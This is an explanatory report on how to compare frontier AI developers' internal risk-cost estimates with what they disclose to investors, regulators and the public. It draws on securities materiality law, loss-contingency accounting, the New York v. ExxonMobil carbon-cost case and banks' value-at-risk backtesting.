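# Comparing AI developers' internal estimates of risk costs with what they disclose

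## What is being compared, and why the figures can differ

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run risks that most software firms do not. A criminal might use a model to build a weapon, a model might act outside its operators' control, or one fault might reach thousands of customers at once. A developer's staff may have estimated how likely such events are and what they would cost. The company also describes these risks to investors in securities filings, to regulators in legally required reports, and to the public in safety publications and speeches. The gap is the difference between the internal estimate and what the company states or implies to outsiders about the same event, over the same period, for the same bearer of the loss. In many industries an analyst could check both figures against a market price, but the risk of an AI disaster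 is not traded, so any comparison has to begin with what each figure measures.

### Probability times loss

An internal risk cost estimate is any figure or range that a company holds privately for the probability of a harmful event, for its cost, or for the two multiplied together. The product is the expected cost:

expected cost = probability of the event in a stated period × loss if it happens

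A 2% yearly chance of a $100 million loss has an expected cost of $2 million a year. If an event has several possible outcomes, the analyst multiplies each outcome's probability by its loss and adds the results. The expected cost is a convenient figure, but it doesn't show how likely or how large the losses are. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $10 billion both come to $1 million, but a company would prepare for them quite differently.

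A company may spread the calculation across several documents. Its legal reserves, the sums its lawyers set aside for claims, come closest to a full estimate in money, but they cover only disputes that already exist or seem imminent. In an insurance application, the company describes its exposure and requests a certain amount of cover, which gives some indication of the size of loss it has in mind but much less of the probability. A risk register, an internal list of hazards, may grade likelihood and severity from one to five, and converting those grades into dollars requires assumptions from outside the register.

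Budgets and decisions only imply estimates. Managers who spend $1 billion a year on safeguards presumably think the spending is worthwhile, but the sum doesn't show whether they are protecting customers, the company's reputation or the world at large. If they compared the expected gain with the expected cost before launching a model, they judged the gain to be larger. The last figures to compare are the probabilities that staff give in surveys, interviews and posts. These are often the most striking numbers available, but each may reflect only the view of the person who gave it.

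There appears to be no public record of a frontier developer's own estimate, in money, of what misuse of its models or loss of control over them would cost. The information that is public falls short of such an estimate in different ways.

The clearest dollar figure comes from a legal case. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, or about $3,000 a book for an initial 500,000 works, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover the payment. Before the agreement, the damages that the authors sought could have reached trillions of dollars, even though the event had already happened, the claimants could be counted and a court could set the amount. None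 of these conditions holds for a model that escapes its operators' control, so the cost of such an event is harder to estimate.

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" in its draft prospectus but gave no amount. The company said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. That figure is a share of an input, and converting it into an expected loss would require knowing what the work was meant to prevent and how well it succeeds.

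Probability estimates from staff are easier to find. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Mint reported. A year later an employee of the company put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Neither estimate came with a cost, and neither report gives a time period. Calculating a cost by multiplying Amodei's 25% by the company's value would assume that every outcome he had in mind would wipe out the company, which he did not claim. The result would be more than $250 billion, based on the expected company value of more than $1 trillion given in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

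The lack of a public record could mean that developers keep their estimates secret or have never made any. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), found a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. A company that never makes an estimate has no gap between estimate and disclosure to measure, however little it discloses, so it may look better in a comparison than a rival that made one.

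### Company loss and third-party loss

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of releasing a model that causes a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected damage to the world is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. The first figure is at least ten times the second, even though both describe the same event with the same probability.

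The smaller figure is the company loss, the part of the damage that falls on the company and its shareholders, up to what the company is worth. The larger is the third-party loss, the damage that falls on everyone else, whether or not the company pays for it. Adding the two would double-count any compensation, which moves a loss from the victims to the shareholders without creating a new one. For modest harms, the two figures can be equal. If a data breach costs customers $2 billion and they recover every dollar in court, both losses are $2 billion. The figures differ when victims cannot prove their case, when a law or contract limits what they can claim, or when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

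In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped American nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap limits what operators pay but doesn't reduce the possible harm. For an AI developer, bankruptcy is the final limit on what it pays. Contracts may do little to lower that limit, since Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses however large they are.

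A company can also suffer losses when its own products cause no harm. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to public backlash and regulation across the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An estimate of threats to the business should include this risk, but an internal estimate of what the company's own models might do would leave it out.

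### What investors can expect to learn

A developer has different disclosure duties to investors, regulators and the public. Its duties to investors are the most developed. Companies that sell shares in the United States must list the risks to their business. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, also forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a company's other statements misleading.

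A risk factor is a passage in a filing that warns investors of something that could harm the business. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* notes that companies write these passages partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, and that they do not necessarily expect the outcomes they list. Investors can therefore learn from a risk factor that an event is possible, but not whether the company privately puts its probability at 0.1% or 10%.

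How much a company must disclose depends on materiality, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The leading case on uncertain events is Basic Inc. v. Levinson, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision. Basic discussed a possible merger with Combustion Engineering for two years. During that time it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or that it knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. Its board accepted an offer of $46 a share in December 1978, and investors who had sold after the first denial sued.

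Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the parties have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule, along with the appeals court's view that falsely denying a fact makes it material, however trivial it is. It instead approved a test from an earlier appeals decision that balances how probable the event is and how large it would be in light of the company's activity as a whole.

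Those are the two terms of the expected-cost formula, but the Court did not tell judges to multiply them. It endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's argument that merger talks can become material early, even though most fail, because being bought out is the death of a small company and so the most important event in its life. The invented developer's shareholders face an expected loss of only $0.5 billion a year, a thousandth of the company's value, but the event behind that figure is the loss of the whole company. On Friendly's reasoning, that event could matter to an investor at a probability where a smaller setback would not. It is uncertain how far a court would extend the argument, because the justices confined themselves to mergers and expressly set aside other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts.

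In the same case, the Court judged how probable the merger was by signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. It therefore made sense to compare what the company had said publicly with its internal records. Limited data do not excuse silence either. In a 2011 case about a cold remedy, the Court found reports of adverse reactions material although they were not statistically significant, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011). The date of each document also matters. Under the model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Securities misrepresentations or omissions materiality*, jurors must judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission, so an estimate made in March cannot show that a filing from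 January was misleading.

All of this concerns the investor's interest. The Court measured a merger's size by its significance to the company that issued the shares. Under such a test, damage to outsiders counts only to the extent that it harms the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. In the example, a filing could disclose the company's whole loss and still leave out nine-tenths of the expected damage.

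### How accountants grade a possible loss

Financial statements follow a separate set of rules. Under US accounting standards, a loss contingency is a possible loss that depends on a future event, and the company grades it by how likely the loss is. KPM, an accounting firm, describes the consequences of each grade.

| Grade | Meaning | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | The loss is likely | Books the loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount or a range; otherwise describes it and explains why it cannot |
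| Reasonably possible | The chance lies between slight and likely | Describes the loss, with an estimate or range, and books nothing |
| Remote | The chance is slight | Usually neither books nor describes it |

The standards attach no percentages to these words. Deloitte's guide *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* leaves the choice to each company's judgment. Two companies that privately estimate the same 50% chance of a loss might describe it differently, and an outsider who reads "reasonably possible" in a note can infer only a wide range of probabilities.

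The table doesn't cover most of the AI risks at issue. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* reproduces the official definition of a contingency, which requires "an existing condition, situation, or set of circumstances" whose outcome later events will settle. A lawsuit over pirated books meets that definition, but a disaster that next year's model might cause is hard to describe as an existing condition, at least until something has gone wrong.

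The accounting grade depends only on how likely a loss is. An accountant would almost certainly call a 0.1% chance remote whether the loss were $5 million or $5 trillion. Securities law also considers size, so an event can be remote in accounting terms and still material under the balancing test in Basic. The absence of an event from a company's accounts is therefore poor evidence that the company thinks it would cost little.

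### Regulators and the public

What a regulator may demand depends on the jurisdiction and need not concern money. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Other criteria include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and its reach, for which the threshold is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. None of these criteria measures damage, so a developer can come under the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models without anyone having estimated the cost of the harm its model might do.

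Members of the public would bear most of the third-party loss but have the weakest claim to see the developer's estimate of it. Negligence law requires the developer to take reasonable care, but people usually learn whether it did so only after the harm. Courts can use an expected-cost calculation to judge whether care was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. This was common practice, but the tug's owner had still breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. A court that applied this reasoning to AI would want to know how costly the developer thought the risk was. An internal estimate would be the obvious evidence, which may give some companies a reason not to write one down.

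### What a missing price takes away

An analyst who obtained an airline's internal forecast of fuel costs could compare both it and the airline's public forecast with the price of fuel futures. If the internal forecast were close to the market price and the public one far below it, the analyst would have reason to doubt the public one. Without a market price, the analyst would know only that the two forecasts differ. The internal forecast might be the work of one alarmed employee and the public one sound, or the internal forecast might be sound and the public one wrong.

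The reasoning in Basic depended on a working market. The US Supreme Court quoted a lower court's description of the market as the investor's "unpaid agent", which does much of the valuing that a buyer would do in a face-to-face deal. A developer's own share price cannot serve that purpose here, because traders form it largely from public information, including the company's disclosures, so it will not reflect a danger that the company has kept to itself. The price also reflects only the company's losses, and in the extreme case not even those. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds perform identically. Comparing the two prices therefore would not show how likely investors think that outcome is.

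An insurance premium would be a better check, since an insurer has its own money at stake and can question the company before setting a price. But insurers currently lack what they need to set one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that data on the frequency and size of losses is missing. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers are more likely to price less extreme harms. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that insurance may be largely irrelevant to harm on a civilizational scale, but that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic.

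### Innocent and culpable reasons for a gap

Two people can agree on every fact and still honestly report very different figures. The invented developer faces a 0.1% chance of disaster each year when its safeguards work, and its finance department records an expected company loss of $0.5 billion for the year. A safety researcher there counts the damage to the world and gets $5 billion. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 1% and the expected damage to about $50 billion. If the researcher also assumes that the safeguards fail, and that the yearly chance is then 1%, the ten-year chance becomes 9.6% and the expected damage about $480 billion, nearly a thousand times the finance department's figure.

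The example changes who bears the loss, the period and the safeguards but keeps the event fixed, whereas in practice the event often changes too. Amodei's 25%, as Mint reported it, covered severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as threats to human existence, while the figure of more than 10% that Semafor reported covered only extinction. The same person could hold both views without contradiction. Until an analyst has matched the event, the period, the bearer and the safeguards, the ratio between an internal number and a public one provides very little evidence about honesty.

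If the figures still differ after matching, the reason may be an honest error. A plaintiff who alleges securities fraud must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, as well as a false or misleading statement. The culpable reasons for a difference are omission, understatement and delay.

Omission means leaving out a fact that is needed to keep the rest of the statement from misleading. In Basic, the appeals court accepted that the company had no general duty to reveal its merger talks, but held that any statement it made could not be so incomplete as to mislead. A developer that described its safeguards at length but left out a test in which they failed could face the same complaint if the failure was material.

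Understatement is harder to prove, because the company has mentioned the risk and the dispute is over how strongly it did so. One recognisable form is to write that something could happen when it already has. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, avoided this in at least one passage of its prospectus. According to CNA, the company warned that it could lose access to certain markets because of investigations into AI-generated sexual images, and added that this "has occurred in the past".

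A company's accounts can show signs of delayed disclosure. SEC staff have often challenged companies that booked a material liability without having disclosed a possible loss in earlier filings, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*. A large loss seldom goes from remote to probable between one report and the next, so a sudden one raises the question of what the company knew earlier. Waiting is not always wrong, since the company may not yet have had a duty to disclose. Basic, however, publicly denied that it was in merger talks. Fourteen months passed between its first denial and the merger announcement, and shareholders who sold in that interval had only the company's statements to rely on.

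## ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

In October 2018, New York State sued the oil company ExxonMobil, alleging that it had misled investors by publishing one carbon cost and using a much lower one internally. A carbon cost is an amount a company assigns to each ton of greenhouse gas it emits, so that its plans allow for the restrictions it expects from governments. Few cases bear so directly on the gap between an internal estimate and a disclosure, because Exxon had to hand over millions of pages of documents and its planners had to explain them under oath. It was the first US lawsuit about how companies manage and disclose climate risks to go to trial, according to White & Case's *Trial Concludes Exxon New York Climate Change Investor Fraud Case* (2019).

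In December 2019, after a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses, Justice Barry Ostrager (2019) ruled against the state in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, finding that it had not proved any material misstatement. Both sides accepted that Exxon had two different carbon costs, but they disputed whether the company had led investors to think the two were the same.

### What each cost was for

Exxon has published a long-range forecast, the Outlook for Energy, every year since about 2007. The Outlook estimates world demand for each fuel and assumes that governments will try to reduce it. It expresses all the policies they might use, from carbon taxes to efficiency standards and renewable-energy quotas, as a single "proxy cost of carbon". For the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, the Outlook projected that this cost would approach $60 a ton by 2030 and $80 by 2040. A higher proxy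 cost lowers forecast demand, which lowers the assumed prices of oil and gas and therefore the expected revenue from any new project.

A separate planning team wrote the DataGuide, an internal manual for about 150 business units. It contained what Exxon called a "GHG cost" (for greenhouse gas), the amount that a particular project might have to pay for its emissions. Planners entered this cost as an expense. The New York Attorney General (2018) instead called it an undisclosed "second set of proxy costs".

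In a brief filed after the trial, the New York Attorney General (2019) put the DataGuide's figure at no more than $40 a ton in developed countries. Planners could replace it with local information. In Alberta, Canada, where Exxon extracts oil from tar-like sands, the planners for one project applied a rate of $24.30 a ton to only 20% of emissions, or $4.86 for each ton emitted. They kept that cost unchanged until 2065.

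| Carbon cost | Dollars per ton | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost, published in the Outlook | $60 in 2030 and $80 in 2040 in OECD countries; about $30 in 2040 in China and Mexico | Forecasting demand, and through it oil and gas prices |
| GHG cost, default in the DataGuide before mid-2014 | Up to $40 in developed countries; none elsewhere in the basic calculation | Estimating a project's expenses |
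| GHG cost applied in a 2015 model of the Kearl oil sands project | $4.86, unchanged to 2065 | Estimating that project's expenses |

In June 2014, Exxon decided to align the two sets of figures for OECD countries from 2030 onwards. When planners applied the higher figures to Alberta, they found what one document called "massive GHG costs", and they went back to using the charges already in law. The important comparison for the oil sands was therefore between $80 and less than $5, not between $80 and $40.

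### What the difference was worth

Suppose a project emits one million tons a year. Its yearly carbon bill is $80 million at $80 a ton and $40 million at $40 a ton, so the choice of cost changes its expected profit by $40 million a year. At $4.86 a ton the bill is just under $5 million, about $75 million less than at $80 a ton.

The state made the same calculation for real projects and estimated that using the lower cost at Kearl reduced the project's projected expenses by more than $11.5 billion. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2018) put the total for fourteen oil sands projects in Alberta at more than $25 billion. Exxon's planners had calculated that applying the published cost at Cold Lake, another of its Alberta sites, would shorten the site's life by 28 years and cut the company's reserves by more than 300 million barrels.

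The Kearl figure is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2060 counts the same as a dollar due today. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a $40 million bill due in 25 years has a present value of only about $5.8 million.

The state calculated damages separately because it was claiming for shareholders' losses, not for what Exxon might one day pay. Its expert, Eli Bartov, ran an event study, which tests whether a share price moved unusually on the day news came out. He chose three days on which he thought investors had learned that Exxon might have misled them.

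- On January 20, 2016, the Los Angeles Times reported that California was investigating Exxon, and the shares fell 2.14%.
- On September 20, 2016, news broke of an SEC investigation, and the shares fell 1.72%.
- On June 2, 2017, the New York Attorney General filed allegations against the company in court, and the shares fell 1.43%.

Only the first fall was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second expert, Peter Boukouzis, multiplied the falls by the number of shares he thought were affected. He got $476 million using the first day alone and $1.6 billion using all three, according to the state's brief. Ostrager gives the lower figure as about $460 million.

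### Why the judge found for the company

New York's Martin Act, the securities law behind the claim, does not require proof that a company intended to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on its statements. This made the state's task easier than a private plaintiff's. The state had to show only that Exxon's statements were misleading and that they mattered to a reasonable investor, and Ostrager ruled against it on both points.

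The judge found that the proxy cost and the GHG cost were different metrics, as the state had conceded before testimony began. The proxy cost covered every policy that might reduce demand anywhere in the economy, while the GHG cost covered only the charges that might fall on a given project, so one would expect the GHG cost to be lower. Exxon also had good reason to let planners depart from the default, because Alberta taxed only part of a site's emissions and ignoring this would have made estimates less accurate.

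In the judge's view, Exxon had also told investors about both metrics. In *Managing the Risks*, a report published in March 2014 after pressure from shareholders, the company described the proxy cost and said its business segments had to include GHG costs "where appropriate". It gave no amounts for the GHG costs and said that, for competitive reasons, it did not publish the economic basis of its investment decisions.

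There was little evidence that investors cared about the difference. The state called no witnesses who claimed to have lost money by trusting the reports. Exxon's shares did not rise when the reports came out. The one stock analyst whose testimony the state used, Roger Read of Wells Fargo, did not read them until about a year later, recalled learning nothing new from them, and continued to recommend the shares.

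Ostrager also rejected the work of both experts. He pointed out that all three of Bartov's events were news of investigations, which can push down a share price even if the company has done nothing wrong. The New York Times had reported a similar investigation in November 2015, and the shares had hardly moved. Boukouzis had replaced the GHG cost with the published cost in 27 of Exxon's internal models, but at least 19 of these were not models for making investment decisions, and he admitted that he did not understand some of them. Even with the higher cost, every model showed a positive cash flow before discounting, and the average return was 12.7% a year.

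The state gave one example of an alleged error in the company's accounts. Bartov calculated that in 2015 Exxon should have written down the value of Mobile Bay, a gas site in the Gulf of Mexico, by $320 million to $478 million. Exxon's auditor disagreed, and Ostrager noted that even the state's figure was less than 1% of the company's market value.

### How well the ruling stands up

The finding that there were two metrics is hard to fault, but it does not settle whether an outsider could have told them apart. The state's best evidence was on that question. Notes from May 2014 for a presentation to Exxon's management committee said that in recent reports "we have implied" that the company used the Outlook's proxy cost when evaluating investments. At the 2016 shareholder meeting, the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said of the published carbon price, "So we choose to put it in as a cost."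 Exxon argued in its defence that it did not put the published price in as a cost, and that the price affected only its forecasts of demand.

Exxon also used the terms loosely. According to the New York Attorney General (2018), the company told investigators in February 2017 that its internal planning documents showed how it "applies its proxy cost of carbon". Later, at trial, it described the cost in those documents as a different metric.

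Read had misunderstood it as well. In a May 2016 research note, he wrote that Exxon placed a proxy cost on all its future developments. In his deposition, which the New York Attorney General (2020) later reproduced, he explained that he cared most about expenses because a company can control them. Ostrager accepted in a footnote that Read had apparently believed the cost was on the expense side, but thought the mistake should not have changed Read's valuation of the shares. That may be right, but at least one professional reader had still misunderstood the cost.

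Ostrager's weakest argument on materiality was that, because Exxon never published its project models, no investor could have relied on the assumptions in them. He concluded that any departure from the published cost could not have changed the information available. But the legal test he had quoted depends on what investors would have thought if the company had disclosed the missing fact. If secrecy made a figure immaterial, no internal estimate could be material, however far it was from the public one. He had other grounds for his decision, so the outcome does not depend on this argument.

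Ostrager also held that no reasonable investor would act on speculative costs twenty or thirty years away. This is plausible for a trader who might sell next month, but less so for the 72 institutions, with nearly $3 trillion in assets, that had written to Exxon in 2013 to ask about those costs. The state's best reply, in a January 2020 letter to a federal appeals court, was that Ostrager had treated buying and selling as the only decisions that count. New York City's pension funds track an index and cannot easily sell, so they protect themselves by voting and by pressing management. Two shareholders had withdrawn proposals for a vote in return for information that Exxon promised. A misleading answer could have mattered to them even if it did not affect the share price.

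The state nevertheless did not appeal, so no higher court has considered the argument. The ruling is most persuasive on damages and least persuasive on whether the disclosures were clear. Ostrager himself wrote that Exxon could perhaps have put the sentence about GHG costs in bold type. He did not have to decide whether $4.86 was a sensible forecast for 2065.

### The other lawsuits

Massachusetts sued Exxon on October 24, 2019, while the New York trial was under way, accusing it of deceiving investors about climate risk and consumers about its products. Exxon tried to move the suit to federal court, arguing in its *Notice of Removal* (2019) that a judge there should promptly dismiss it. A federal judge sent the case back to the state courts, and in 2022 the state's highest court refused to dismiss it. The case appears not to have gone to trial so far.

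Investors had sued earlier, in November 2016, in a Texas class action called Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil. The judge let most of it proceed in 2018 because he thought a reasonable investor would probably find it significant if Exxon had applied a lower carbon cost than it disclosed. Law360's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al* reports that he declined to end the case after Exxon won in New York. But in August 2023, according to the Climate Litigation Database, the court refused to let investors sue as a group over the carbon costs. Law360 quotes the court's finding that Exxon had "sufficiently rebutted" those allegations.

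The rest of the case went to trial in April 2026. *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), by Exxon's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, puts the amount at stake at $3 billion. On May 14 the jury found for the company on every count, according to The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026). The verdict provides little evidence about the two carbon costs. The jurors were instead deciding whether Exxon had misrepresented the value and profitability of its Canadian bitumen and its Rocky Mountain gas, according to Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026).

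### Checking an internal projection against events

In all these cases, lawyers compared one of Exxon's figures with another. Nobody could check either figure against the true cost of carbon in 2040, because that year had not arrived. Enough time has passed, however, to check Exxon scientists' predictions about the climate. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested those predictions in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Science, 2023).

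The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by Exxon scientists for projections of global temperature. They compared each projection they found, dating from 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the scientist misjudged how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or because people emitted more or less than expected. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison that adjusted for the difference in emissions and other influences on the climate.

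Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the observed warming. On average, Exxon's scientists had predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The study also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The average score was between 67% and 75%, about the same as for projections by academic and government scientists at the time.

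This backtest, a check of past estimates against what then happened, answers a question that the New York trial could not. A company can't easily dismiss a private estimate as one employee's speculation if it later proves accurate. The researchers also compared the projections with public statements in which Exxon had stressed how uncertain climate science was. The result is limited as evidence of concealment, though, because some of the projections came from published papers, and they forecast temperature rather than what warming would cost Exxon.

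### Rules on publishing an internal carbon price

Exxon published its proxy cost voluntarily and could choose how to describe it. In 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board tried to make such disclosures more uniform by issuing IFRS S2, a climate reporting standard that applies where national regulators adopt it. It requires a company to explain whether and how it uses a carbon price in its decisions, and to state the price per metric ton that it uses to assess the cost of its emissions. On a natural reading, the standard would have required Exxon to disclose its GHG cost, which the company kept private, as well as or instead of the proxy cost.

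The European standard, ESRS E1, goes further. The version adopted in 2023 requires a company to describe the type of carbon price it uses, the activities the price covers and the main assumptions behind it. The company must also explain whether that price is consistent with those used in its financial statements, for example when it tests whether an asset has lost value, which was the issue at Mobile Bay. The EU has since reduced the number of companies that must report and begun simplifying the standards.

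In March 2024, the SEC adopted a US climate rule that would have required companies to disclose an internal carbon price if it was material to how they managed a climate risk. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending it. That September, the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence, so American companies have not had to comply.

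### Reconciling two figures

Even if a rule required a company to publish both figures, readers would still have to work out why they differ. Accountants handle this with a reconciliation, which lists the steps from one figure to the other, with an amount and a reason for each. An analyst could have drawn one up for Exxon before alleging anything.

Before June 2014, the difference between $80 and $40 was mostly a matter of definition. The larger figure included efficiency standards and other policies that no oil project pays for directly, so both figures could have been honest estimates of different things. That explanation no longer held for later decades once Exxon aligned the two costs. Its planners now assumed that by 2030 developed countries would replace most other policies with a single carbon price, which would make the two costs the same. Yet the 2015 model for Kearl still used $4.86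 a ton for 2040, and that difference needs another explanation.

| Step | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Published proxy cost for 2040 | 80.00 |
| Use the existing rate in Alberta instead | −55.70 |
| Charge it on 20% of emissions | −19.44 |
| Cost applied at Kearl | 4.86 |

The sizes of the two steps depend on their order. If the analyst first cuts the share of emissions to 20%, that step removes $64 and the lower rate removes only $11.14, so a reconciliation should state the order it follows. In either order, both steps assume that Alberta's law will stay unchanged for decades, although Exxon had told shareholders that it expected limits on emissions to tighten. Tillerson testified that Alberta's government did not want to put the oil sands out of business, which is a reason to expect mild treatment, and he may have been right. But a difference in definitions cannot explain these conflicting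 expectations about future law, which are the part of the gap that deserved investigation.

The same exercise can also show that two figures agree when they seem to conflict. Suppose an AI developer's staff privately estimate a 3% yearly chance of a misuse incident costing more than $100 million, while the company tells a regulator that the yearly chance of a misuse incident causing deaths is 0.5%. The private figure is six times the public one. But the two figures agree if the staff also believe that one in six of the costly incidents would cause deaths, and that every incident causing deaths would cost more than $100 million.

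## Banks' internal risk models

Every trading day, large banks estimate how much they could lose on their trades the next day and report the estimates to their supervisors. A bank can compare each estimate with its actual result by the next evening, while Exxon's planners must wait until 2040 to learn whether $80 or $4.86 a ton was the better forecast for that year. Understatement is therefore probably easier to measure in banking than in any other industry.

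Banks also have a clear motive to report low figures. Supervisors require a bank to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to its risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that let a large bank estimate those risks with its own models. A higher estimate means the bank must hold more capital, which is expensive to raise. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, calculated that the banks they studied needed about $1.7 billion of capital each for trading risk in 2008. On average, that was about half of what a bank paid in dividends that year.

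A bank's supervisor receives the output of the bank's own model, so the internal and disclosed estimates are formally the same. Researchers therefore look for a gap between what a bank reports and what it would have estimated if its capital requirement did not depend on the estimate. They cannot observe the second figure directly, so they infer it from later losses, other banks' estimates for the same borrower, or the interest rates banks charge.

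### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million, it expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two to three times a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

VaR depends heavily on how far the bank expects prices to move. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. A bank whose results have a standard deviation of $20 million should report a VaR of about $47 million. If it assumes $16 million instead, it reports about $37 million, which is 20% too low. Its losses will then exceed the reported figure on about 3% of days rather than 1%.

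The Basel backtest counts those days, which supervisors call exceptions, over 250 trading days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the current standard, requires a bank to count them twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count is used. A day for which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as an exception.

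The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone (older versions of the rules called the amber zone yellow). Each zone has a multiplier that the supervisor applies to the bank's capital requirement. The last three columns of the table show how often a bank would fall in each zone, depending on how often its losses really exceed its VaR. They are derived from probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

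| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | True rate 1% (accurate) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The table shows the test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real error. After a year of daily data, a model whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter pass mark would catch more inaccurate models but also fail more accurate ones. If a single exception were enough to fail, the test would reject 92% of accurate models. The committee therefore created the amber zone, where the bank has to supply more information about its model, instead of setting a single pass mark.

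The bank that reported 20% too little should expect about eight exceptions in a year, which would raise its multiplier by 25%, from 1.50 to 1.88. If its capital estimate was also 20% too low, the higher multiplier only brings the requirement back to almost exactly what it would have been had the bank reported honestly. The committee intended this, since it chose the increases to restore a 99% standard. But the bank keeps what it saved before the exceptions accumulated, and by then it may be able to raise capital more cheaply.

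### Checking estimates against losses

Begley and colleagues used exceptions to test whether banks report less risk when capital is scarce. They collected 497 quarterly observations from figures that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe published between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should have a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in a hundred, so the number of exceptions can be compared fairly between banks that take more risk and banks that take less.

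With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks' overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but it varied widely over time. It was 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The models overstated risk before and after the crisis and understated it during the crisis, when supervisors most needed accurate estimates.

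A crisis can cause exceptions even at a bank that reports its risk honestly, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' stake as a share of its assets) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that the usual increase of 1.17 corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low.

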